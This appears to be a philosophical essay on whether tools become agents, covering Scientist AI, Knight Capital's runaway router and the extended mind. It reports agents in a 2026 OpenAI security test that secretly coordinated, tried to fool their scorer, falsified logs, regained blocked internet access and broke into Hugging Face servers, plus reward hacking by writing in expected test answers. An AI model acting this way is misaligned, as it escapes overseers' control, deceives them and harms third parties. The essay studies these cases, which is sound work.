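Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that even a tool with no interest in acting might recommend that people turn it into an agent. His argument goes roughly like this:

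1. Someone asks the tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available.
2. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be more capable than any of the others.
3. For most goals, the tool would achieve more by acting than by answering questions.
4. So the best plan will often be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

This need not be explicit in the plan, which might involve copying the software into an agent, or getting people to consult the tool so often that they always end up following its advice.

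One reader objected that a tool told to do something finite and then stop wouldn't create an agent, because the agent would carry on. The reply was that the tool can stop after suggesting a plan, even if the plan is to create an agent. That is correct, but it also shows that "want" in Armstrong's title is mostly a figure of speech. The tool gives a plan a high score, but unless it also chooses its words for their effect, it doesn't push anyone to carry the plan out. The traveller, for example, can ignore a suggestion that she hand over her card.

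Another reader asked how to stop people from gradually making a tool more like an agent when each step seems like a good idea. This may be the more serious problem. Without needing a machine to suggest it, engineers gave language models new commands one at a time, including commands for searching, paying and running code.

### What agents gain by acting

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, thinks agents will outcompete tools for two reasons. Agents get more done because they don't wait for people, and they become more intelligent because acting helps them learn.

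The argument about getting things done relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If human review takes a share h of the time, and everything else becomes k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

If review takes up half of a process's time, making everything else ten times faster speeds it up by a factor of about 1.8, and even an infinitely fast machine could only make the process twice as fast.

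Better machines also make it more tempting to skip the review. Suppose a booking takes twenty minutes, ten for the search and ten for the traveller to check the result. If she stops checking, bookings go twice as fast. If a better machine cuts the search to one minute, her check takes ten of the eleven minutes, and skipping it makes bookings eleven times as fast.

Human review may also come to make a machine's decisions worse. Gwern describes how this happened in "advanced chess", in which a person and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters did well by choosing among the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicking the wrong square, decided more and more games. People now mostly contribute by preparing openings before the game.

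Gwern's argument about intelligence starts from the fact that a learner does better if it can choose what to examine. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature above which a vaccine spoils, and there are 1,024 possible values. If it has to choose all its tests in advance, it needs 1,023 of them to be sure of finding the right value. If it can choose each test after seeing the last result, it can test the middle of the remaining range and discard half the values each time, so it needs only ten tests, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

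Most problems offer smaller savings, but Gwern finds the same advantage in many of them. A medical trial can stop early when the result is clear. A program can choose which examples to learn from, how long to work on a difficult question and when to consult a database.

But choosing what to examine is a very weak kind of agency. Gwern counts even attention, the mechanism that lets a language model use context, as a way of taking action, and by that standard every chatbot is an agent. The laboratory's program selects informative tests, but it needn't favor one temperature over another. The danger increases when gathering information changes the world, such as when a program can run experiments on people or make whatever it is trying to predict simpler.

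Gwern also offers what the essay calls a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can do anything a tool can do, simply by answering questions and taking no other action. If V(π) measures how well a machine does when it follows strategy π, then

max V(π) over agent strategies ≥ max V(π) over tool strategies

because every tool strategy is also an agent strategy. Similarly, someone who buys a car can still walk.

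Gwern assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act and that it looks far enough ahead for exploration to pay off. The proof also depends on the agent finding its best strategy, which is harder when there are more strategies to search. V must also include everything people care about. If it measures only whether the traveller arrives on time and within budget, the agent's best strategy might be to cancel a stranger's booking to free up a seat. The agent would then score higher on V than any tool, but by doing something the traveller would never have approved.

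The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, but he disagrees about where intelligence comes from. He thinks it is hard to find a better way of turning computing power into intelligence than training a model to predict a fixed dataset. He compares the trained predictor to a forklift, and says that a light adapter on top makes the predictor a useful chatbot. For GPT-3.5, he says, the predictor accounted for 99.9 per cent of the computation.

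That figure describes an older generation of models, and developers have since spent much more on rewarding reasoning models for correct answers. But rewarding a model for correct proofs doesn't obviously give it preferences about anything except proofs. Barak's picture makes a powerful thinker without aims seem possible, but it also suggests that such a thinker would soon be given aims, because adding the adapter takes few resources.

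### Whether harder problems make machines more driven

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think intelligence and drive are much harder to separate. In *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book, they argue that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Longer tasks require more initiative, and training rewards whatever succeeds, including undetected cheating. They also point out that companies are trying to build agents because users and investors want them.

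Suppose a program is learning to repair software, and the test that checks its repair sometimes won't start. One version of the program reports the problem and stops, while another restarts the machine, gets the test running and finishes the job. The second version earns more reward, so training strengthens its habit of removing obstacles. After thousands of different tasks, it might try to remove almost any obstacle, including one that somebody put there on purpose.

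But a machine can overcome obstacles during a task without having a lasting aim. A chess engine defends its king against every attack but does nothing to stop someone from closing the program. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by writing in the expected answers. That resembles taking a shortcut more than relentlessly pursuing a goal. Their examples also come from models that developers had trained with rewards, so they are weak evidence about a machine that learns only to predict.

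Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a drive confined to one task can still do harm while the task lasts, and that tasks are getting longer. This is a good answer, since a machine can have instrumental goals even if its only final goal is to finish one task. It is a reason to be wary of training machines to complete long tasks by themselves, but it doesn't show that solving a hard problem requires caring about anything beyond that problem.

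### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a detailed plan for a machine that thinks without having aims. One part, the world model, would generate theories that could explain the available data. The other, the inference machine, would use them to estimate how probable an answer Y to a question X is. It would average over the theories instead of relying on the best one, and weight each theory T by its probability given the data D:

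P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

Suppose the traveller asks whether her flight will be late. On one theory, which has a probability of 0.7, a storm will reach the airport and the chance of a delay is 90 per cent. On the other, the storm will miss the airport and the chance is 20 per cent. The machine would answer 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69 per cent.

Scientist AI would also be trained on different data from a language model. Language models learn to imitate text written by people, and Bengio and colleagues think the models may pick up human drives such as self-preservation in the process. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation could explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems, even though this did not help with the user's task. Scientist AI would learn from records of who said what, so it would explain people's aims without adopting them. If a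 hotel's website says the beach is five minutes away, the record would state only that the website says so. Scientist AI would separately estimate whether the claim is true, and could consider that the hotel may have made it to attract guests.

Several constraints are meant to keep the system from becoming an agent:

- **Fixed data.** Training adjusts the machine's weights to fit a fixed set of data, so it can't improve its score by changing the world. A machine rewarded for accurate forecasts over many years could do so by making the world more predictable.
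- **One correct answer.** Given the data and the starting assumptions, each question has a single correct probability, so a fully trained machine has no room to choose an answer for its effects. Contradictory questions are an exception. The probability is then zero divided by zero, and any answer fits, so the system has to reject such questions.
- **No memory.** Each question starts afresh, and the machine can't carry a plan over from one question to the next.
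- **Imaginary settings.** People can ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. This helps with forecasts that make themselves true. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause a run on it, while a forecast that it will survive can prevent one, so a machine that took its own influence into account could choose between two accurate answers.

Scientist AI would become an agent if someone put it in a loop like the booking agent's and kept asking it what a person with a certain goal would do next. The loop would supply the goal, actions and memory that the designers had left out. Bengio and colleagues accept that a user could do this on purpose or by accident. They also warn that even asking for plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals, since a plan that is likely to succeed may include gaining money or avoiding interference.

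The proposed defence is a guardrail in which another copy of Scientist AI would estimate how likely an answer is to cause harm, and the system would withhold the answer if the estimate was too high. The same check could block dangerous actions by ordinary agents. Yoshua Bengio says in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that the guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors.

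### Progress since 2025

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. According to TRT World, he planned to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading models.

The main result so far is theoretical. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require training to be "consequence-invariant", which means that no part of it may reward or select a predictor for what happens when people use its answers. Developers couldn't choose between two versions by checking which one's forecasts had turned out better in use. The predictor could still forecast the consequences of actions, including those of its own answers.

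In one of their examples, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast sets the odds. A predictor could steer the number to 7 by forecasting a rise whenever it was below 7 and a fall whenever it was above. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this in the example because its forecasts must mirror each other on either side of zero. But it could still steer the number to zero, a gap they acknowledge.

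They then ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the risk of some specified harm by more than an agreed amount even with the guardrail in place. They prove that

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group of predictors that fit the training objective about equally well. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

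Suppose a catastrophe requires forty particular wrong answers, each describing a dangerous step as safe, and an untrained predictor has an independent one-in-two chance of giving each one. Then R is (1/2)⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Even if training made dangerous predictors a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one would be about one in a billion.

These numbers are invented, and the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards such errors. But a neural network's errors often have a common cause. If a predictor wrongly classified a chemical as harmless, it might give all forty wrong answers at once. The theorem assumes a limit on C, and researchers would need experiments to test whether that limit is low enough in a real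 system.

The 2026 paper also leaves out several dangers, including misuse, agents that people build on top of the predictor, and errors caused by missing data. It describes what the program that labels the training data must do but doesn't provide a finished program. *AI Safety* treats the predictor as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

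LawZero has also published experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The models could easily identify which sentence they had been processing when researchers disturbed their internal activity. The researchers suggest that a model might use this kind of signal to detect when it is being trained. This would matter for any safety test that relies on a model behaving the same way in training and in use.

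If Scientist AI works as planned, it will think in the sense used here, because it will infer theories from evidence, use them to make predictions, and change its answers when the evidence changes. It will also remain a tool, as long as nobody puts it in a loop. Such a machine seems possible. Nothing in the debate rules it out, and base models that already draw some inferences are modest evidence for it, although nobody has shown that a thinking tool could match the best agents. P2 is still true of many machines, because a thinker with a task can form plans that nobody stated, but it doesn't follow that every thinker will have a task of its own.

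### Whether people would keep a thinking tool

Even if people can build a powerful thinking tool, they may turn it into an agent. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio says most leading laboratories still prefer autonomous agents because they promise quick profits and lower costs. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between companies and between countries favours autonomous systems, and that only global coordination can prevent this. They hope countries will find it easier to agree if a safer kind of AI already provides many of the benefits.

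The pressure to move from tools to agents is stronger in some fields than in others. Under Amdahl's law, human review greatly slows high-speed trading, where a person can't keep up with decisions that take microseconds, but adds little delay where another step is much slower. One of Gwern's examples of a tool is a program that picks out promising drugs for doctors to test on patients. If the tests take five years and the doctors spend two weeks checking the program's choices, skipping the check would save less than 1 per cent of the time. Gwern also grants that laws and the fear of rare disasters can slow the move to agents.

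A software guardrail could check an action much faster than a person can. But a company that replaced human review with one would be running an agent with a tool inside it, and the agent's safety would depend on how accurate the guardrail's estimates were. The company would also have to pay for a second system as capable as the first, which its competitors might choose not to do.

The traveller, who books perhaps one trip a month, loses little by reading the agent's proposal and pressing "buy" herself, but a travel company that sells ten thousand trips a day would have to pay people to read and approve each proposal.

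## Whether a machine must think to be dangerous

A company that lets software act without checking it can lose a fortune even if nobody believes the software can think. According to the US stock market regulator (SEC, 2013), this happened to Knight Capital, an American trading firm, on 1 August 2012. Knight used a program called a router to send its customers' orders to the market. In 2005 the firm moved a piece of the router's code, which broke an old function that was no longer supposed to run, but nobody removed the function. In late July 2012 staff installed new code incorrectly, which allowed certain orders to trigger the broken function. It had no working check for whether an order was complete, so it kept sending more.

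In the first 45 minutes of trading, the router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212. Knight traded more than 397 million shares and eventually lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them.

The router was dangerous because it was fast, it had direct access to the market, and nothing compared the orders going out with the orders coming in. Making it more or less thoughtful wouldn't have changed any of this. Thinking and the ability to act can vary separately, which gives four combinations:

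| | Can't act on the world | Can act on the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Doesn't think** | A pocket calculator | Knight Capital's router |
| **Thinks** | A person who is fully paralysed | The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 |

Placing the agents in the last cell assumes that language models sometimes think, as the experiments on their internal states suggest. A reader who rejects that evidence would place the agents one row up, next to the router.

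### Unthinking machines with unwanted aims

Knight's router doesn't refute the dividing-line argument, because the argument doesn't cover accidents. Under P1, an unthinking machine serves only its users' aims. The router served nobody's aims for 45 minutes, but it wasn't pursuing an aim of its own either. A counterexample to P1 would have to be an unthinking machine that pursues something its users don't want.

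OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recalls a good candidate, from about ten years earlier, for a machine that pursued a goal without thinking. A program learned to play a boat-racing game by earning points. Its developers wanted it to race well and had used points as a convenient measure of that, but it learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. An observer would predict the boat's course much better by assuming that the program was after points than by assuming that it was trying to win. Yet the program was a small network that reacted to the game, and there is little reason to say that it moved from one thought to another.

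A defender of P1 could say that the aim was the developers' because they chose the points. But by that reasoning, the aims of any machine trained by reward are its developers', however well it thinks, and P2 loses many of its best examples. The defender could instead say that the boat program did think a little, but then thinking starts at such a low level that the dividing-line argument's warning applies even to programs that play video games.

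So P1 is probably false, although the boat did no harm. It repeated one bad behavior in one game and had no way of finding others.

Under P3, a machine can act against people if and only if it has aims or plans of its own. The "only if" part follows almost directly from the strict definition of "acting against" people. The "if" part is less certain, because a machine may have its own aims but no means of pursuing them.

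### Whether speech is an action

Bengio and colleagues describe a person with locked-in syndrome who can think but has no affordances. But most people with the condition can still move their eyes. After a stroke in 1995, the French magazine editor Jean-Dominique Bauby could move little except his left eyelid. He dictated a book, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, by blinking when an assistant reciting the alphabet reached the letter he wanted. He could have used the same blinks to instruct his bank or to tell a damaging lie about a colleague. A very narrow channel is enough to affect the world if someone at the other end will act on what comes through it.

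In *Don't mistake chatbot intelligence for consciousness*, the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that the more developers train a chatbot to express fear, attachment or pain, the better equipped it becomes to manipulate its users. The chatbot doesn't need to feel any of these to manipulate them.

A program can influence people without acting on them, though. A rain forecast empties the beach, but the forecasting program doesn't choose the forecast for that purpose. If a chatbot says it is lonely in order to keep people talking, it is acting on them. The main difference from a robot arm pushing a box is that people can refuse. Being able to refuse protects each person fairly well, but it protects the public less. If a message persuades only one reader in a thousand, sending it to ten million people still persuades ten thousand.

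A thinking machine would therefore be unable to act only if it had neither tools nor an audience. Few people would pay to run such a machine. The "if" in P3 fails for a mind that is completely cut off, but any machine that people consult and that has aims of its own would have at least some ability to pursue them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during OpenAI's security test of its own models, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, which nobody had asked them to do. OpenAI published its account on 26 August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of agents' actions and chains of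 thought.

In the ExploitGym test, an agent must break into a practice program through a specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without the internet. According to METR, about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

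Many of the agents were working on tasks that couldn't be done. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the published paper about the test and concluded that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent the following days looking for a way to fool the scorer.

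METR found that most agents joined the attack on Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. It had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could give several reasons, which included getting information about the scorer or access to it (97 agents), getting solutions or records of earlier attempts (89), and helping other agents (21). OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check where a flag came from, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

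These findings have limits. METR didn't have time to check the sorting carefully, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary of the same title that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, because there were far too many for three people. A chain of thought can also misstate why a model did something. It is better evidence of what the model planned, because an agent that works on a problem for days has to write down many of the steps.

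In July, before these accounts came out, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was just completing a task. It quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The records support his view that there was no malice, but not the claim that the AI didn't know it was hacking. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the practice server. Another called the attack "outside intended scope", noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and decided to continue. A few agents refused to take part, but of the 533 that had already been using the message board for some hours, more than 90 per cent joined.

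By the strict definition, the agents acted against the people they served. OpenAI had asked them to break into practice programs, and they tried to fool its scorer and get into another company's servers. No outsider had given them those goals, and OpenAI writes of "dangerous actions that no human directed".

The agents certainly formed instrumental goals of their own as they worked on their tasks, and some may also have had aims beyond those tasks. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and looked for whatever might be useful to the "collective". METR describes agents that risked failing their tasks, or ended their own runs, so that other agents could learn something about the scorer. It is hard to see this as pursuing the user's goal by bad means, since the agents were giving that goal up. But the behavior may have been a habit left over from training in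 which agents worked together, and nothing shows that it would have continued after the test.

People who disagree about machine minds can agree that Hugging Face had intruders on its servers and on the damage done, but they will describe the incident differently. Someone who shares Margaryan's view would say that a company failed to contain its tools, while Cappelen and Dever's view would lead someone to say that the agents understood they were overstepping and did it anyway.

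If the sceptic is right that the agents don't think, then machines without thought pursued something their users had never asked for, and P1 is false in a case that did real harm. Denying that the agents think would then show only that the line between helpful tools and dangerous agents is in the wrong place. If the agents do think, the attack is consistent with the argument but doesn't establish that thinking made them dangerous.

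One of OpenAI's later experiments suggests that much besides the ability to think affects how dangerously a model behaves. The company measured how often a model compromised the surrounding infrastructure during the same test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product, which don't change whether the model can think. This is the company's own figure, and it applies to one kind of misbehaviour in one test.

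### Danger without experience

The attack also led people to ask whether the agents were conscious. In Nautilus' *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn’t Human-Like?* (2026), an interviewer asked the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith whether the news had changed his mind about conscious AI. He said it hadn't and called the two matters "very separate". In his view, consciousness depends on a nervous system, including the large-scale electrical rhythms that doctors record with electrodes on the scalp. A language model has no such system, but it can still be "cognitively extraordinary".

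Godfrey-Smith thinks having a point of view comes from being an agent that takes in what is happening and responds sensibly. On his account, an industrial robot that has many sensors and learns from the results of its movements has the beginnings of a point of view, while a language model scores very low. If he is right, the robot is closer to being a subject than the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so how close a system is to being conscious is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

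The interviewer suggested that deceiving programmers "in the interest of self-preservation" must involve some kind of subjectivity. METR's evidence doesn't fit that description well, because nearly all the deception was aimed at an automatic scorer, and some agents volunteered to end their own runs.

Consciousness could make a machine more or less dangerous. A machine would have a reason to protect itself if it could suffer, but it might also hold back from harming others if it could feel for them. Even without any experience, a machine can still work out that a server contains something useful. Schneider also separates intelligence from consciousness when she writes that a superintelligence "could be experientially empty".

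### What reasoning adds to the risk

Reasoning makes a machine harder to stop, because it can find another way when people block the first. Knight's router would have been harmless again once its engineers had removed the broken function. In early July, before the attack, OpenAI's engineers found that agents had gained improper access to an internal system. They closed the known route and rebuilt the system, which happened to erase an earlier message board. But on the day the rebuilt system was ready, agents found another way to set up a board and regained access to the internet.

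This also means that the two columns of the table aren't fixed. OpenAI had given the agents few affordances, and the agents used them to get more. An engineer who restricts a calculator knows what it will be able to do tomorrow, but the same restriction on a good reasoner holds only if the engineer hasn't missed a way around it.

A reasoning machine, unlike the boat program, can also apply what it has learned in settings where nobody wanted it to. OpenAI trains some agents to divide up work and talk to each other, and it believes the secret message boards began when agents did the same in places where they were supposed to work alone. It also found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the system had increased during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training had then reinforced them. Only OpenAI has reported on how the behaviour arose, because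 its agreement with METR left out that question.

Concealment doesn't always take thought. A stick insect hides from birds without knowing what they look for. But natural selection took a very long time to fit the insect to its predators, whereas the agents read about a scorer and began planning how to deceive it within hours. METR found that agents had falsified the log of their actions in at least 96 of the records, about 7 per cent. The cases it saw were small, obvious tests. Agents rarely wrote about deceiving people, although one wrote an innocent description for a harmful change to Hugging Face's code. People rely on the same logs that the agents were learning to falsify, so it may not matter much whom the agents meant to deceive.

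A machine can also detect a test without thinking. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. Engineers had written this behaviour into the code, where investigators could find it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the blackmail scenario as staged even though nobody had written a rule for doing so, and its behaviour depended partly on that identification. When a model can do this, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

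Reasoning doesn't have to be good to be dangerous. The agents attacked Hugging Face because they had drawn a false conclusion about how OpenAI would score them. A less capable machine might not have understood the paper about the test, in which case it would have handed in the flag and stopped.

Reasoning also provides some protection, because it let some of the agents notice that they were doing something wrong, which a router can't do. When one agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, another vetoed the email as manipulation, and the first obeyed. But the protection was uneven, since the agent that objected had earlier found the login details that got the group into Hugging Face. METR concludes that such scruples only rarely limited what the agents did. It found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

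The written reasoning was more useful to people overseeing the agents. OpenAI had programs that monitor chains of thought, but it wasn't running them on these tests. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it found they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This was a retrospective test, and such monitoring depends on agents continuing to write down their plans.

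Signs of thought are a fair reason to look harder at a machine, because one that reasons well can come up with its own plans, disguises and ways around a restriction. Its makers can then no longer list what it might do by reading their design. But someone who watched only for thought would have missed the danger in Knight's router and worried needlessly about a predictor that has no aims.

### What rules use instead

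Regulators have to act before philosophers agree on what thinking is. The rule that Knight broke, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires firms with direct access to the market to have controls on the orders they send. It applies because of what a firm's system can do, and it would apply in the same way to a system that could think.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 seems to come closer to using thought as a criterion. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and may adapt after people start using it. The system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, in order to meet explicit or implicit objectives. The outputs must be able to influence "physical or virtual environments".

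The Act's "inference" is much broader than the kind in which one thought serves as a reason for another. A spam filter that has learned from old emails infers, in the Act's sense, that a new one is probably junk. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so Knight's router would probably fall outside the definition. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give a traditional chess program, which searches ahead and scores positions by hand-written rules, as another example of software that can fall outside it. That program looks more like a thinker than the spam filter does. The definition mostly depends on whether people wrote the rules, which is a sensible test for a law because nobody can check learned behaviour by reading a list of instructions.

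"Autonomy" is also a modest requirement. The preamble explains it as some independence from human involvement, and "varying levels" includes systems with very little. The law doesn't treat a system as dangerous just because it meets the definition. The heaviest duties depend on what people use a system for, such as choosing among job applicants. The Act presumes that a general model is highly capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations, whether or not any of them amounted to thought.

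AI companies set their own thresholds by what a model can do. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, among other possibilities, it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", given only a high-level goal. Testers would apply this threshold by watching whether the attacks succeed. Devising a new strategy probably takes some thinking in practice, but a machine like Block's that somehow found its attacks in a stored table would cross the same threshold.

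After the attack, OpenAI began to require monitoring of the chain of thought whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. The rule applies according to how capable a model is and whether it can act. It doesn't require the chain of thought to be real thinking, but monitoring would be useless if the text had nothing to do with what the model did next.

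In its progress report for June, METR (2026) describes a scale that depends on something more like a mind. METR grades incidents by how deceptive an agent was and by how far it "knowingly" went beyond what the user intended. Knight's router would score zero on both measures. Applying the second measure requires deciding what the agent knew, but a thin sense of knowledge is enough. For example, the agent may have written that an action was out of bounds before taking it.

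## Tools that become part of a person's own thinking

The booking agent and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were separate from the people they worked for. *Erewhon* also describes machines as extensions of their users, so that a man's train is part of him as his legs are. The dividing-line argument has little bearing on such machines, because it is about whether a machine will act against its user, and people don't usually worry that a part of themselves will do that. But a train doesn't do any of its owner's thinking. If an extension does some of a person's reasoning, that person may be unable to tell which of their conclusions or aims are their own.

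### Leaving the clerical work to the machine

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) reports that he tracked his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours converting the figures and then needed only seconds to see the answer. He was the only subject and admitted that the sample was inadequate. If 85 per cent were typical, a machine that did all the preparation would leave room for nearly seven times as much thinking in the same hours (1/0.15 ≈ 6.7).

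In Licklider's division of the work, people would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle the rare situations that nobody had programmed for, because the computers of 1960 stopped whenever something unforeseen came up. The machines would search, calculate, plot graphs and test hypotheses against data.

He also wanted computers to help people formulate questions. Many problems are hard to state until someone has tried a few answers, and he hoped a computer could expose flaws in the reasoning along the way. He had noticed, with some embarrassment, that he chose what to attempt largely by how much clerical work it would take. A machine that removes this work therefore changes what people choose to do, even if it never suggests a goal.

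Licklider wrote that people would supply the goals "at least in the early years". He expected machines to eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions, and he thought the partnership between people and machines might last 10 years or 500.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) imagines an architect designing a house on a steep hillside. The architect enters the thickness of the floor and walls, and a computer, which Engelbart calls a "clerk", draws the building on a screen. When the architect checks whether sunlight reflected off the windows could blind drivers on the road above, the computer calculates that one window will reflect strongly between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect thought to check for glare, and he will decide what to do about the window.

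Engelbart wanted to help people understand complex situations in ways that suited their own needs, so his project almost by definition left the choice of purposes to them. He also gave the person most of the "executive" work of deciding which method to use and when, which he traced to habit, strategy and intuition. But he attributed the increased intelligence to the whole system of a trained person with equipment, language and methods. For example, he predicted that people using a typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts would start to compose differently, writing down thoughts in any order and rearranging them later. People who have reorganised their work around a machine may be much less capable without it.

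### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that an outside object can literally be part of someone's mind. Their first example is Tetris, a computer game in which players turn falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Imagining a 90-degree turn takes about a second. Turning the shape with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button, and players often press it to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant turned the shape, we would call that part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

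Clark and Chalmers suggest that a tool, such as a calculator someone always keeps clipped to her belt, might take part in her mental *processing*. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates this from their more contentious claim that particular *beliefs* can lie outside the brain.

They argue for this by comparing two people who go to a museum. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street too.

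1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the information was in her memory, ready to guide her.
2. Information counts as a belief because of the role it plays in guiding what a person does.
3. The notebook entry plays that role for Otto.
4. So Otto had the same belief before he looked it up, and the notebook was part of it.

Premise 2 is functionalism about belief, so the argument won't persuade anyone who thinks, as Searle did, that what a mind is made of matters. A critic could also say that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers answer that we would then have to mention the notebook when explaining nearly everything Otto does, which would be as pointless as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory.

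They name four features that make Otto's notebook such a clear case:

- He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is there because he did.

They are unsure about the last one, because people may pick up some beliefs without ever consciously endorsing them.

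| | Does the user consult it as a matter of course? | Is it easy to reach? | Does the user endorse its contents automatically? | Did the user endorse them earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto's notebook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calculator | An accountant might | Yes | Usually | No, each answer is new, though the user may trust the method |
| Chatbot | Some people do | Yes, with a connection | Trusting users do | Not for new answers |
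| Brain implant | Yes, if it is always on | Yes | Probably | Only if it stores what the person has learned |

Being inside the head does not make an implant any more a part of its owner's thinking. An implant that supplied facts from an encyclopaedia its owner had never read would meet the last condition less well than Otto's notebook does.

Under the third condition, what a chatbot writes becomes part of a user's mind only if she stops checking it, but a sensible user does check it. Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would likewise fail their conditions unless a user was unusually reliant on computers, good at using them and trusting. Clark is more hopeful in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argues that people have always built outside resources into their thinking, and that fears about AI resemble Plato's fear that writing would ruin memory. But he also wants people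 to learn when such tools deserve their trust.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think the argument for the extended mind confuses being connected to a mind with being part of one. They mock it by asking why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and answering that it was coupled to a mathematician. This is a little unfair, since Clark and Chalmers say that Otto, not his notebook, has the belief. Their other objection, that mental states have content of their own whereas ink has only the content people give it, is harder to answer.

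A chatbot might escape that second objection. If the experiments on models' inner representations are right, its states may be about things regardless of who is reading its answers. But this would make it look less like part of the user's mind and more like a second thinker. Clark and Chalmers accept that one person's beliefs can be partly in another person's head, as when a very close couple rely on each other's memories. But each partner still has their own mind, and can forget, misremember or lie.

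### A train pass, with a calculator and with a chatbot

Suppose the traveller also commutes to her office by train. A day return costs 14 euros and an annual pass costs 1,650. She expects to go in three days a week for 44 weeks, so she types the numbers into a calculator:

3 × 44 × 14 = 1,848 euros

The pass would save her 198 euros. Now suppose she asks a chatbot instead. It replies that people with jobs like hers go in less often than they plan and that two and a half days a week is more realistic. Day tickets would then cost

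2.5 × 44 × 14 = 1,540 euros

so it advises her not to buy the pass. Both calculations are correct. They differ over half a day a week, and the chatbot supplied that half-day itself.

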